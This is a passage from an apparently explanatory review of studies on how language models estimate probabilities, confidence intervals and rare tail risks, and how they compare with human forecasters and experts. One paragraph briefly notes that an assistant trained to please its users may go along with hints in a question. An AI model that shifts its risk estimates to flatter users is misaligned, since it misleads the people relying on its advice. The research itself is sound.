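Cho and Koshiyama (2026), in *OptimismBench*, asked 16 models about 60 everyday situations, such as whether a student will pass an exam. In one question they asked for the probability of success, and in a separate one for the probability of failure. They define a score called Skew:

Skew = P(success) − (100 − P(failure))

If a model gives success a 70% chance and failure a 40% chance, its Skew is 70 − (100 − 40) = +10. Fourteen of the models had a positive average Skew, from +4.2 for Google's Gemini Pro 3.1 to +16.6 for the small model GLM-4.7-flash. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored +10.0. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 scored −5.1 and −7.7. Cho and Koshiyama conclude that the fourteen models with positive scores are optimistic and the two Claude models are pessimistic.

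The formula doesn't support those labels. It simplifies to P(success) + P(failure) − 100, which stays the same if the two answers are swapped. A model that gives success 40% and failure 70% also has a Skew of +10, which counts as optimistic even though the model rates failure as more likely. In the paper's opening example, a model gives a startup a 70% chance of success and a 15% chance of failure. Its Skew is −15, which counts as pessimistic even though the estimate that looks too low is the one for failure. Cho and Koshiyama also define separate averages for the success and failure questions. These could show whether a model is optimistic or pessimistic if there were right answers to compare them with, but the situations have none.

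A positive Skew shows that a model rates an event as more likely when the question names it than when the question names its opposite. GPT-5.4's answers to opposite questions add up to about 110, as if naming an event raised the model's estimate of its probability by five points. None of the accounts of human judgment above predicts this, because they all predict that complementary answers add up to 100. It looks more like a tendency to agree with the question.

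This seems to conflict with GPT-5's near-perfect totals. One possible reason is that Cho and Koshiyama asked the two questions of a pair separately, while GPT-5 took the test from the earlier political study, in which people answered both in the same block. A model that sees both questions together can easily make the answers match.

Training a model as an assistant can increase or reduce the effect. Cho and Koshiyama compared models before and after this training and found that Skew rose by 15 to 41 points in all four Llama pairs and fell by 6 to 16 points in all five Qwen pairs. The bias disappeared when the question included the odds. When told that a programme accepts 25% of applicants, every model repeated that figure.

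The benchmark can't show whether models overlook outcomes, because the question always names the outcome. It also provides little evidence about unlikely outcomes, since Cho and Koshiyama chose situations where a reasonable estimate lies between 20% and 80%. Five extra percentage points make little difference to a 50% risk but would multiply a 1% risk by six.

### Choices between gambles

Both of the following experiments gave models the outcomes and recorded their choices, which tests how models weigh outcomes without requiring them to think of any themselves.

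Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, had GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash choose between two options 100 times, and compared them with 110 people. Neither the models nor the people knew the odds, but they saw the results of both options after each choice. In the rare-loss task, the safe option always gave 0 points, while the risky one gave 1 point with 90% probability and lost 10 points otherwise. The risky option's expected value was 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 10 = −0.1, so the safe option was better on average. The rare-gain task reversed the signs, which made the risky option better.

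| Task | Better choice | People took the risk | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare loss of 10 | Safe | 71% | 82% to 90% | 74% to 85% |
| Rare gain of 10 | Risky | 28% | 33% to 49% | 14% to 16% |

The ranges cover supplying the history as an ordinary conversation and as a full summary before every choice. People and models both chose as if the rare payoff mattered less than it should. This pattern was stronger in the models than in people in six of the eight comparisons, and both exceptions were GPT-4o mini in the rare-gain task.

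The models reached that result with a cruder strategy, mostly basing their choices on the previous round. After a loss of 10, they avoided the risky option once, and by the following round the loss had almost no influence. In the rare-loss task, someone who always picks whatever paid more last time would choose the risky option about 90% of the time, because it pays more in nine rounds out of ten. GPT-4o mini chose it in exactly 90% of rounds when given the full summary. People followed a less predictable pattern, in which they were least sensitive to a rare loss three rounds after it happened and then grew more wary again.

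This is discounting, since the losses appeared in the conversation. But the models had to reply with a single letter, so there is no reasoning trace to show whether they considered the loss and dismissed it or never considered it.

Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, found models that weighed outcomes much better. They gave 20 models and 360 people single choices between two gambles. The prompt either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or showed 20 or 100 past payoffs, from which the reader had to work out the odds. The researchers compared each set of choices with those of an imaginary agent that always takes the higher expected payoff.

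The leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose very much like this agent, with correlations between 0.86 and 1. Models without reasoning training had correlations below 0.5. The correlation for people was only 0.14, partly because the researchers had picked gambles on which people tend to depart from expected payoff. Replacing the stated odds with a history had little effect on the choices of GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, somewhat more on Gemini's, and a large effect on those of the other models. Comparisons between related open models suggested that training in mathematical reasoning was the main cause of the difference between the two groups of models.

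The two studies conflict less than their main findings suggest. GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash are both conversational models, and Ge and colleagues also found that conversational models do badly with histories. The tasks also differ, since Horowitz and Plonsky's models made 100 linked decisions with feedback after each, which encourages them to react to the latest result, while Ge and colleagues showed the whole history at once and asked for one decision. Nobody has run current reasoning models through the 100-round task, so they might react to the latest result too.

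### Whether the weakness is in raising outcomes or weighing them

These results and the evidence on omitted diagnoses are not enough to conclude that reasoning models weigh rare outcomes properly and merely fail to bring them up. If that were true, anyone who could supply a good checklist of dangers could rely on the model for the rest.

The choice experiments support part of this. When the prompt gives the outcomes and their odds, the best models come close to the arithmetically correct choice. Even GPT-4 almost never ignored how common a disease was when interpreting a screening test, a well-known mistake among human doctors, in *Cognitive biases and artificial intelligence* (Wang and Redelmeier, 2024). *Artificial intelligence exhibits human-like cognitive errors in medical reasoning* (Petrova, 2025) reports that GPT-4 answered 93% to 94% of those questions correctly.

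But choosing between gambles with known odds is mostly multiplication, which is close to what mathematical training rewards. The engineer's assistant has a harder job even after someone mentions the backup. It must estimate how likely the backup is to be corrupt and how much harm losing the records would do, and no prompt supplies either number. OptimismBench suggests that models are unreliable at this middle step, since they repeated stated odds perfectly but contradicted themselves when they had to produce their own. The missing-premise experiment gives another reason for caution, since DeepSeek-R1 usually ignored doubts it had raised itself.

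The unlikely outcomes in these gambles were also not very rare. Horowitz and Plonsky's unusual payoff came up one time in ten, and Ge and colleagues give 70% and 30% as an example of their stated odds. By the missed-sample formula, a history of 20 payoffs would omit a 1% disaster 82% of the time, and in those cases even a model that weighed the history perfectly would ignore the disaster.

An experiment could separate the three steps by asking the engineer's question in three forms. The first describes the migration without mentioning the backup. The second adds that the backup might be corrupt. The third adds that the chance of losing everything is 1% and that the loss would be $2 million. If a model recommended waiting in 20, 50 and 95 of 100 runs, the increase from 20 to 50 would be the effect of raising the danger, and the increase from 50 to 95 would be the effect of supplying the estimates.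 The five remaining failures would be errors in weighing. In this invented example, a checklist alone would fix less than half of the failures. No published study has run all three forms on the same model, so the claim that the weakness lies in raising outcomes is plausible but untested.

### When naming an outcome is a hint

Another problem with the step from 20 to 50, and with every experiment of this type, is that naming an outcome suggests it matters. People seldom bring up dangers they consider irrelevant, so a listener who takes a mention as a hint will often be right. An assistant trained to please its users has another reason to go along with the hint. In either case, the estimate can rise even when the original was fine. If the assistant had already allowed for a 1% chance of a corrupt backup, a mention that raises this to 6% makes its advice worse.

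Slovic and colleagues describe the same effect on the public. In the 1970s, biologists drew attention to the remote risk that newly created organisms might escape from their laboratories. The discussion that followed made the danger vivid, and public alarm grew though the risk remained hypothetical. Leaders in the field later regretted raising the issue.

Small additions to a prompt can change a model's estimates a lot. In OptimismBench, adding one sentence of good news raised estimates by 13 to 15 points, and adding one of bad news lowered them by 7 to 10. Part of this is reasonable, because a founder's ten years of experience is evidence about a startup. Still, if an estimate shifts by a few points after someone names a danger, the shift is no larger than a single added sentence can produce. The same problem affects prompts that warn a forecaster that a trend may break.

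As with sentences inserted into a trace, the standard control is to name something equally alarming but irrelevant, such as a fire at an old data centre that holds none of the records. Only the extra rise from naming the corrupt backup, beyond the rise from naming the fire, can be a correction. This comparison also removes the inflation that the noise account predicts, because both versions name one extra item. The irrelevant danger should be plausible, because one that is too ridiculous would make it obvious to the model that the prompt is a test.

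A researcher can run a stricter test by stating the odds. Given the engineer's costs, waiting is the right advice only if the chance of a corrupt backup is above about 0.25%. The researcher can therefore mention the corrupt backup in every version, giving it a probability of 1% in half of them and 0.1% in the rest. A model that weighs the risk will advise waiting only in the 1% versions, while a model that reacts to the mention alone will advise waiting in all of them.

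A third control changes where the mention comes from, much as Russo and Kolzow changed the story behind their fault tree. The prompt can explain that a program picked the corrupt backup at random from a list of 500 possible faults. It still names the danger just as visibly, but the user's choice of words no longer gives a hint. If the estimate rises as much as it did when the engineer seemed worried, the model had probably overlooked the backup before it was mentioned. Reasoning models may need these controls less than others do. Ge and colleagues found that swapping the positions of the gambles or describing gains as losses swayed conversational models but barely affected reasoning models. Nobody has checked whether reasoning models are as steady when a user names a danger.

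A prompt can also lead a model to consider an outcome without naming it. Wang and Redelmeier gave GPT-4 a patient's details in two different orders and asked for open-ended recommendations. When the description began with the patient coughing up blood, GPT-4 listed pulmonary embolism, a potentially fatal blood clot in the lungs, every time. When the same facts began with a history of chronic lung disease, it listed the clot in only 26% of answers. GPT-4 could clearly identify the danger, and both descriptions contained all the evidence for it, so this looks like an omission that depends on where the description starts. The order could itself be a mild hint, since doctors tend to open with the main complaint, and GPT-4 is several generations old. Still, the result suggests a simple precaution. An operator can ask the question several times with the facts shuffled and collect every danger that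 comes up, which mostly avoids the problem of suggesting an outcome by naming it.

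## Forecasts and confidence intervals: how models treat the tails

Naming a danger in a question can hint at the answer, and asking for an amount avoids this. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant for a range that has a 99% chance of containing the length of tonight's outage. The question names no danger, so the assistant has to come up with whatever could make the outage long, such as losing the backup.

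One interval proves little, but researchers can collect intervals for hundreds of questions with known answers and measure their coverage, the share that contain the true value. Good 99% intervals should contain about 99 of every 100 answers.

### Intervals that miss a third of the answers

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 order-of-magnitude questions from the Science Olympiad, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania (about 10¹³). The main models were GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a low-cost Grok model, which gave their confidence intervals as a lowest and a highest power of ten. On average, their 99% intervals contained the right answer only 65% of the time.

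Asking for a higher confidence level barely helped. GPT-4o mini's intervals contained the correct answer 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90% confidence, 59% when they asked for 95%, and 64% when they asked for 99%.

Newer models do better, though on a different kind of question, but their intervals still contain the true value less often than they should. In *QuantSightBench*, Qin and Andriushchenko (2026) asked 11 models for 90% intervals on 1,000 figures that later appeared in the news, such as the silver market's supply deficit for 2025. The models could search an archive of earlier articles. The share of intervals containing the true value ranged from 61.5% for DeepSeek v3.2 to 79.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It was lowest for very large quantities, falling below 65% for most models when the true value was over 100,000.

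### The perception tunnel

Epstein and colleagues explain the flat coverage with a theory they call the perception tunnel. They suppose that a model infers a reasonable distribution for the answer but, on each query, uses only a slice of it. It then reports the quantiles of that slice as if nothing lay outside. If the slice holds a share c of the probability, a 99% interval covers

coverage = 0.99 × c

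Coverage of 65% implies that c, the share of the probability the model considers, is about 0.66, so the model would be ignoring about a third. In the simplest version, the model considers the central part of the distribution and loses both tails equally. Epstein and colleagues instead place the considered part at random, which gives the same coverage but means that one run may lose mostly high values and the next mostly low ones.

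The theory also predicts what happens at other confidence levels. A useful rival is a model that uses a complete bell curve but makes it too narrow. The table sets both accounts to give 65% at the 99% level and compares them with GPT-4o mini:

| Level requested | Slice with c = 0.66 | Bell curve that is too narrow | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 45% | 63% |
| 95% | 63% | 52% | 59% |
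| 99% | 65% | 65% | 64% |

GPT-4o mini's results are much closer to the slice. The news forecasts also fit the slice better. For the three models that Qin and Andriushchenko tested at several levels, coverage fell further short as the requested level rose from 80% to 95%. A slice produces this pattern, whereas the shortfall from a bell curve that is moderately too narrow shrinks over that range.

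Another result suggests that GPT-4o mini gives some probability to values that its stated intervals leave out. Epstein and colleagues had the model answer with a single whole number and read off the probabilities of the possible first tokens. Intervals built from these probabilities covered 85%, 89% and 90% of the answers at the three confidence levels.

### Other causes of narrow intervals

A model that gave the same interval at every requested confidence level would also have flat coverage. So would a model that often put its interval in the wrong place. If it confused units on 35% of the questions and was off by a factor of a million, no interval of reasonable width would contain those answers. Coverage would stay near 65% at every level, even though the model had not neglected a tail in its reasoning.

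FermiEval's format may also have contributed to the narrow ranges. Models had to use whole powers of ten and keep their replies under 256 tokens, which left little room to consider how an estimate could be wrong. A model that considered only a few possible values would also give a narrow range, because a small sample is likely to miss rare values.

The wording of a question can matter even more. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) found that models' 95% intervals for population statistics covered only 9% to 44% of the true values, depending on the model and its settings. One question asks for the percentage of people from Germany who are extremely conscientious, with a "95% confidence interval". In a survey report, that phrase usually refers to sampling error, which is at most about 3 percentage points for a sample of 1,000 people. A model that reported this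 margin would give a narrow interval without having overlooked anything. Inaccurate estimates also contributed to the low coverage. On questions from an American health survey, the models' median answer was 18%, while the true median was 40.3%.

Hobor et al. and Epstein et al. both corrected the intervals with conformal prediction, which sets a margin using questions with known answers. In the FermiEval version, the researcher measures how far each true answer lies outside the model's interval, counting the distance as negative if the answer lies inside. With 500 questions and a target of 99%, the margin is the fifth-largest distance, and the researcher extends both ends of every new interval by that amount. This raised coverage to about 99%.

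The correction depends on new questions being similar to the old ones, and it adjusts the range without identifying why it was wrong. It might extend the engineer's outage range from four hours to three weeks, but the engineer couldn't tell from the new range that the backup should be tested.

### Forecasts that get worse with capability

Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026) found in *Is Capability a Liability?* that more capable models handle extreme values worse on some long-range forecasts. The researchers asked models for the 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90% quantiles, then compared each model's accuracy with its score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many standard tests.

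For their first questions, the researchers had computer players play FreeCiv, an open-source strategy game about building an empire. They paused each game partway, gave the models a long written description of the world, and asked about its future, such as how much money a civilisation would have. The games were new, so no model could have learned the outcomes in training. At the shortest of seven forecast horizons, more capable models forecast better, with a rank correlation of +0.67 across 28 models. At the longest, the correlation was −0.42, with a 95% interval from −0.72 to −0.02.

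The reversal appeared in all four quantities that often collapse, namely money, territory, population and number of cities. It didn't appear in the number of technologies, which can't fall, or in the overall score. Only the result for money was statistically significant by itself.

To find the cause, Merrill and colleagues simulated 50 epidemics with a standard model that divides people into susceptible, infected and recovered. On each day,

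new infections = β × S × I / N

where S and I are the numbers of susceptible and infected people, N is the population, and β is the transmission rate. If β is 0.3 and 15% of infected people recover each day, infections grow by about 15% a day at first. Continued for 150 days, that growth would multiply them more than a billion times, although the simulated populations had at most a million people. A public health measure then cuts β, and cases peak and decline.

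The forecasting models saw 60 days of unlabeled, rising numbers and forecast up to 210 days ahead. More capable models again did worse, with a correlation of −0.62 between capability and performance. In a control where the numbers grew in a straight line before a similar drop, more capable models did better (+0.61). Neither fast growth nor a crash is unusual in text about epidemics, but the models seem to have trouble when a crash follows accelerating growth.

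The same reversal appeared in real data on COVID-19, American house prices and hyperinflation. The researchers chose these cases because the trend was known to have broken, so the cases can't show how often the problem occurs. The measles data are better evidence because their 1,339 series cover every usable season in every state from 1928 to 1962. The correlation was +0.64 at two weeks ahead and −0.41 at 20 weeks ahead. Influenza, which rises less steeply, showed no reversal.

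### How the scoring rule hides the problem

These results depend on the scoring rule. The Brier score takes a yes-or-no question and squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. Merrill and colleagues mainly used the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS, which judges the whole distribution:

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1[z ≥ y])² dz

F(z) is the probability the forecast gives to a value of z or less, and y is the actual value. The term 1[z ≥ y] equals 1 when z is at least y and 0 otherwise. The formula adds up the Brier score over every possible threshold z, and lower is better for both scores.

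Suppose two forecasters predict how many measles cases a town will have in a week, and the town turns out to have 100. The Brier score in this table is for the question "Will there be more than 200 cases?"

| Forecast | Brier score | CRPS |
|---|---|---|
| 80% chance of 100 cases, 20% chance of 300 | 0.04 | 8 |
| 90% chance of 100 cases, 10% chance of 10,000 | 0.01 | 99 |

The second forecaster has the better Brier score because they put less probability above 200. But they placed that probability at 10,000 cases. CRPS adds a penalty of 0.01 for each of the 9,900 cases between the outcome and 10,000, while the Brier score does not depend on how far above 200 the probability lies.

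The real forecasts showed the same pattern. For the game quantities that can collapse, Merrill and colleagues turned the models' quantiles into answers to yes-or-no questions. Capability had a correlation of +0.50 with accuracy when the Brier score was applied to these answers, but −0.51 under CRPS. For measles forecasts 16 weeks ahead, the Brier score favoured more capable models at all nine thresholds tested, the highest of which only 10% of outcomes exceeded. The more capable models' worse CRPS results therefore seem to come from values that outcomes rarely reached.

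How much this matters depends on the decision. A hospital that will open another ward if cases reach 200 can use the second forecast, but one deciding how many beds to buy could waste a lot of money by relying on it.

### Upper quantiles that are too high and too low

Merrill and colleagues trace the reversal to the 90% quantile. More capable models raised it to follow the growth, while their 10% quantile barely moved. A model that neglected disasters would not do this, since a higher upper quantile for an epidemic allows for a worse outbreak. Instead, the more capable models underweighted the chance that the trend would break, which would be good news in an epidemic but bad news for a treasury or a house price.

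The break was a common outcome in the games and the simulations, not a tail outcome, and the models gave it too little weight. Treasuries fell more than 40% from their peak in 91% of the game worlds, and the simulated epidemics were designed so that their trend would reverse.

The upper quantiles were also often too low. Averaged over models, only 61% of outcomes for the collapsible game quantities fell below the stated 90% quantile at the longest horizon, and only 21% did for measles at 16 weeks. In most measles seasons the quantile was too low, as in the interval studies, and more capable models came closer to the correct 90%.

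A few very large overshoots can add more to a forecast's penalty than many small shortfalls. The standard penalty for a 90% quantile is 0.9 points for each case by which the outcome exceeds it and 0.1 points for each case by which the outcome falls below it. Suppose a model sets the quantile 300 cases below the outcome in eight seasons, and in two others sets it at 100,000 when the outcome is 400. The eight shortfalls add 2,160 points and the two overshoots add 19,920, about 90% of the total.

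### A currency reform, raised and dropped

Merrill and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a price series from Brazil's hyperinflation of 1985 to 1989. The model wrote that "hyperinflation could also stabilize (currency reform)", and then that it would follow the trend. Its median forecasts were about seven million times higher than the actual prices.

The model considered the currency reform but discounted it, so a checklist of things that can end a hyperinflation would have added nothing. Lack of historical knowledge doesn't explain the error either. When the researchers asked four models what had been happening in each of 12 such economies, 46 of the 48 answers identified the crisis.

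This is a single quotation, and the paper doesn't count how many responses mentioned a reform. A search of all the responses could show whether models usually raised the possibility and then dropped it or usually never raised it, which the quantiles alone can't show.

### Whether reasoning makes forecasts more extreme

Eleven of the 28 models in the game experiment had reasoning switched on. Among them, the correlation at the longest horizon was −0.56, stronger than the −0.42 for all 28. This is weak evidence that reasoning makes the problem worse, because with so few models the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.87 to just above zero. The correlation was also stronger, at −0.79, among six models that could reason but had reasoning switched off.

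Merrill and colleagues also reran Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1 on 300 measles series with extended reasoning. At 16 weeks, their average CRPS (lower is better) changed by +4, −5 and −22 points respectively, from scores between 520 and 628. GPT-5.1 improved by about 44 points at 8 and 12 weeks. For these models, reasoning did not cause or fix the long-range errors.

Reasoning had a far larger effect in a clinical study. In *TRIAGE*, Jang, Chu and colleagues (2026) had two open models predict from medical records whether each of 3,228 patients would die in hospital. The risk score was the probability the model gave to its answer token. The models' confidence in the likelier outcome was spread between 50% and 100% when they answered immediately, but clustered near 100% when they reasoned first. After reasoning, gpt-oss-120b's lowest confidence for any patient was 99.98%.

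Part of this comes from how the researchers measured risk. gpt-oss-120b ended 71.7% of its rationales with a verdict, such as a statement that the patient was likely to die, and the other model, Qwen3-14B, did so in 44.1% of its rationales. After writing such a sentence, a model will almost certainly give the matching answer, so the probability of the answer token reflects agreement with the text more than the patient's risk. Uncertainty can still appear as variation between runs. If three of ten runs predict death, each with near-total confidence, the ten runs together suggest a risk of 30%.

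The rationales also cited signs that favoured one outcome and left out signs against it. The question asked about death, so the models were overlooking evidence rather than the outcome itself. Jang, Chu and colleagues added a sentence telling the models to weigh the evidence for survival and for death, and measured risk as the share of ten runs that predicted death. The average gap between predicted and actual death rates fell from 0.236 to 0.205 for gpt-oss-120b and from 0.583 to 0.575 for Qwen3-14B.

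Training helped much more than the added sentence. The researchers trained a model to write a separate argument for each outcome and then answer without stating a verdict in between. Across five hospital datasets, its calibration error was 82.8% lower than that of a competing method based on a language model. The training also used patients' real outcomes, so the two-sided format may explain only part of the improvement.

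*Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why longer reasoning could inflate confidence. If a model adopts a hypothesis at the start and later text tends to support it, the trace looks more and more consistent, while the chance that the hypothesis is right stays the same. The argument assumes that the model never switches hypotheses, but the provisional answers recorded by Datta and colleagues show that models often do.

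Other tests disagree about whether reasoning improves calibration:

- On questions from prediction markets, *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found that GPT-5.2 at a very high reasoning setting was less well calibrated than simpler models.
- In the news forecasts, more reasoning effort raised the coverage of Claude Opus 4.5's 90% intervals from 65% to 73%, but GPT-5.1 did best at medium effort.
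- Hobor and colleagues found that more effort made intervals wider without significantly improving their coverage.
- *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right for five reasoning models, and 0.48 for the others. A high correlation doesn't rule out overconfidence, since a model that was always 20 points too confident would have a perfect one.

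*Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (2026) compared 15,282 traces from 15 models and found that training models to reason made them acknowledge uncertainty more often. But these acknowledgments were often either unrelated to whether the answer was right or associated with wrong answers. Many caveats in a trace are therefore not good evidence that the final probability accounts for them.

### Calibration below 10%

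Models seem to do better when a question names an unlikely event and asks for its probability. Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, gave 12 models 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, along with summaries of recent news. The models were typically overconfident about events they considered likely, but they seemed fairly well calibrated for events with less than a 10% chance of happening.

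This counts against the idea that models treat every unlikely event as impossible. We can learn much less from it about risks of 1% or 0.1%, because the group below 10% mixes very different probabilities. If 60 questions fall into that group and three of the events happen, the result is consistent with a true average rate anywhere from about 1% to 14%.

Scores averaged over all questions are even less informative about rare events. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, imagine 50 questions with a 50% base rate and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who predicts the 5% questions perfectly but gives only the base rate on the 50% questions gets an average Brier score of 0.125. A forecaster who gives only the base rate on the 5% questions but improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the 50% questions gets about 0.10, which is the better score because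 lower Brier scores are better.

If the true probability of losing the backup is 1%, a forecaster who always says 0.1% raises the expected Brier score from 0.0099 to just under 0.0100, so a tenfold error worsens the score by less than 1%. The same error worsens the expected logarithmic score, which is based on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, by about 25%. The logarithmic score also becomes infinitely bad if a forecaster gives zero probability to something that then happens, so it is better suited to detecting neglected tails.

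Even a well-calibrated forecast can be uninformative. Paleka and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives each of 100 cardinals a 1% chance of becoming pope, which is perfectly calibrated but gives no information about who will win. Similarly, an assistant could put the risk of data loss at 1% for every migration and be right on average, while failing to flag the one whose backup had shrunk to 3 gigabytes. For risks with no track record, such as new kinds of AI-enabled cyberattack, researchers can compare a model's estimates only with those of experts.

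Models could be fairly well calibrated on named events and still give narrow intervals for amounts if they mainly fail to think of what might cause an extreme value. A Metaculus question names the event, but a model asked for an interval has to think of possible events itself. The studies used different models and questions, though, so the difference could have other causes. A cleaner test would ask the same model both ways. For example, if a model says there is a 99% chance that an outage will last less than four hours, a researcher could ask it in a fresh conversation for the probability that the outage will last longer than four hours. An answer of 5% would conflict with the first forecast, which implies at most 1%, although part of the increase could come from the hint in the question.

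### Warnings, domain labels and repeated estimates

General warnings have done little to improve forecasts. Merrill and colleagues told models that "the current trend may or may not continue", but more capable models still tended to be less accurate. With the warning, the correlation between capability and accuracy went from −0.54 to −0.60 on COVID-19 and from −0.59 to −0.50 on hyperinflation. On house prices, it weakened from −0.67 to −0.26.

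Telling the models what the numbers represented had more effect, but not in every case. Naming the country and start date of a COVID-19 series raised the correlation from −0.49 to +0.39. For measles, saying that the series showed a communicable disease raised it from −0.50 to −0.08 at 20 weeks. Naming the hyperinflation made no difference. Models may also have remembered what happened after a named date, which would help them forecast a past epidemic but not a future one.

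*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 37 changes to a basic prompt on four older models without reasoning training, using 100 yes-or-no questions. A warning against overconfidence changed the Brier score by 0.000. A premortem, in which the forecaster imagines having been wrong and looks for the reason, improved it by 0.008, and starting from the historical frequency of similar events improved it by 0.011, but neither improvement was statistically significant. Asking for Bayesian reasoning made the score worse by 0.030 and moved forecasts further from 50%, from an average distance of 13 percentage points to 20.

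The premortem is the prompt most directly aimed at omitted outcomes, but this experiment was a poor test of it because the questions already named the event and the Brier score barely changes when a forecast is corrected from 0.1% to 1%. A premortem might still help the engineer's assistant think of the backup.

Asking a language model for several estimates in one answer can make its judgments less accurate. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested prompts that request five probabilities, each with a weight, and average them. In one example, a model put the chance that a keen birdwatcher drives a long-haul truck and belongs to a birdwatching club at 2%. Its five estimates ranged from 0.5% to 5% and averaged 1.925%, close to the original 2%. In a separate experiment on problems with known answers, asking for weights raised three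 measures of error by 2 to 4 percentage points.

Five estimates in one answer are not independent, just as the steps of a trace are not. Separate runs avoid this, but the result depends on how the operator combines them. If the perception tunnel theory is right, each run uses a different random slice of the distribution. The median lower bound and median upper bound from many runs would still cover only about 65% of the distribution. If each slice is 66% of the distribution, the lowest and highest bounds from 20 runs would cover about 96% on average.

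Epstein and colleagues prove that suitable quantiles of the bounds converge on the correct interval as the number of runs grows, but their experiments don't test this method. The method fails if every run omits the same outcome, such as losing the backup.

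## Comparisons of language models with human risk assessors

Professional risk analysts list what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each outcome is, and state their assumptions. Language models can now attempt all of this, and in several studies people either did the same task or checked the models' work. Nobody knows the right answer for many of these risks, so a disagreement between models and people doesn't by itself show who is mistaken.

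### Estimating the damage from AI-assisted ransomware

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, estimated the yearly damage from nine kinds of cyberattack in which the attackers use AI. Each estimate combines four factors: the number of attackers, how many attempts each makes per year, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the damage a successful attempt causes.

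Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the factors for ransomware attacks on small companies. They used a version of the Delphi method, in which experts answer separately, discuss their answers and then revise them. For each factor, each expert gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they were that the true value lay within that range. They repeated this for AI systems of increasing ability, defined by the hardest hacking task the AI could solve. The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer the same questions in the roles of five invented experts.

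A computer then picked an expert at random, drew a value for each factor from that expert's ranges, and calculated the total damage. Repeating this many times gave one distribution of yearly damage for the people and another for the model.

The model's probabilities were close to the experts', differing by 6% on average and never by more than 15%. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower than theirs. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total damage were much higher than the model's, in some cases over ten times as high.

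To compare the tails of distributions with such different scales, Murray and colleagues subtracted the median from every value and divided by the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the distribution. If the median is $10 million and the middle half is $8 million wide, damage of $50 million becomes (50 − 10)/8 = 5. After this adjustment, the experts' tails grew heavier as the assumed ability of the AI rose. The model's tails showed no clear trend and were thinnest for the best AI available in October 2025, the middle of the three ability levels.

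Narrow ranges also lowered some of the model's average estimates. In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, it implied less damage with current AI than with none. Part of the reason was that it expected clumsy AI tools to get in the attackers' way. But it also replaced wide, lopsided ranges with narrower and more symmetrical ones. For quantities, the calculation used a distribution with the mean

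mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose the damage from an attack without AI runs from $1 million to $33 million, with a most likely figure of $2 million and a mean of $7 million. If a model raises the most likely figure to $3 million but cuts the highest to $8 million, the mean falls to $3.5 million, even though the model's estimate for a typical attack is higher.

The prompt included the original ranges, so the model had information that very costly attacks were possible. It seems more likely to have discounted these attacks than overlooked them, although it could have read the high figures without thinking of the events that could produce them.

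### Why a thinner tail may not be a mistake

No one can observe the true distribution of damage from AI systems that don't exist yet, so the tails of the experts' estimates may be too heavy. The experts were also an imperfect standard, since one of them apparently ignored the figure for attacks without AI and gave an estimate three times lower.

The way the researchers combined the answers also affects how heavy the tail is. Suppose eight experts put the damage between $0.8 million and $1.2 million, and the ninth puts it at $20 million. After the adjustment, the ninth expert's figure lies more than 80 interquartile ranges above the median. The combined distribution has a very heavy tail even though only one expert expects a disaster. Murray and colleagues found that the experts disagreed more about quantities as the assumed AI became more capable, which would make the combined tail heavier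 even if no individual became less certain. Five roles played by one model are likely to disagree less than separate experts do.

There are still reasons to distrust the thinner tails. Uncertainty should usually grow as questions get further from experience, but the model's did not grow consistently. Its estimates of total damage also sometimes fell when the hardest task the AI could solve became harder, even though the prompt said the AI could also do all the easier tasks. Where the true values are known, as in the tests of confidence intervals, models' ranges are usually too narrow.

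### The same questions put to other models

Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware exercise with GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz is also an author of the original study.) Each model played five experts, and also a mediator who summarised the first round of answers before the experts revised them. Both panels stayed close to the human medians on probabilities but not always on quantities. These are the medians after the second round for the most capable AI considered:

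| Quantity | Without AI | Human experts | GPT-5.1 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attackers | 10 | 30 | 27 | 175 |
| Attempts per attacker per year | 200 | 400 | 310 | 900 |

Multiplying the two rows gives about 12,000 attacks a year for the experts, 8,400 for GPT-5.1 and 157,500 for Claude Opus 4.1. Language models therefore do not all give low estimates, and a user who consulted only one could get a figure far above or far below the experts'.

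The tails also differ between subjects. Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known study in which climate scientists estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea level. For 2050 under strong warming, both models gave medians of about 65 millimetres, roughly half the scientists' 120. But the models' ranges were skewed towards high values and widened with later dates and greater warming, as the scientists' did. The original study came out in 2019, so the models may have been trained on it. Even so, the result shows that models can produce tails that widen for later dates, at least on a subject with a large literature about uncertainty.

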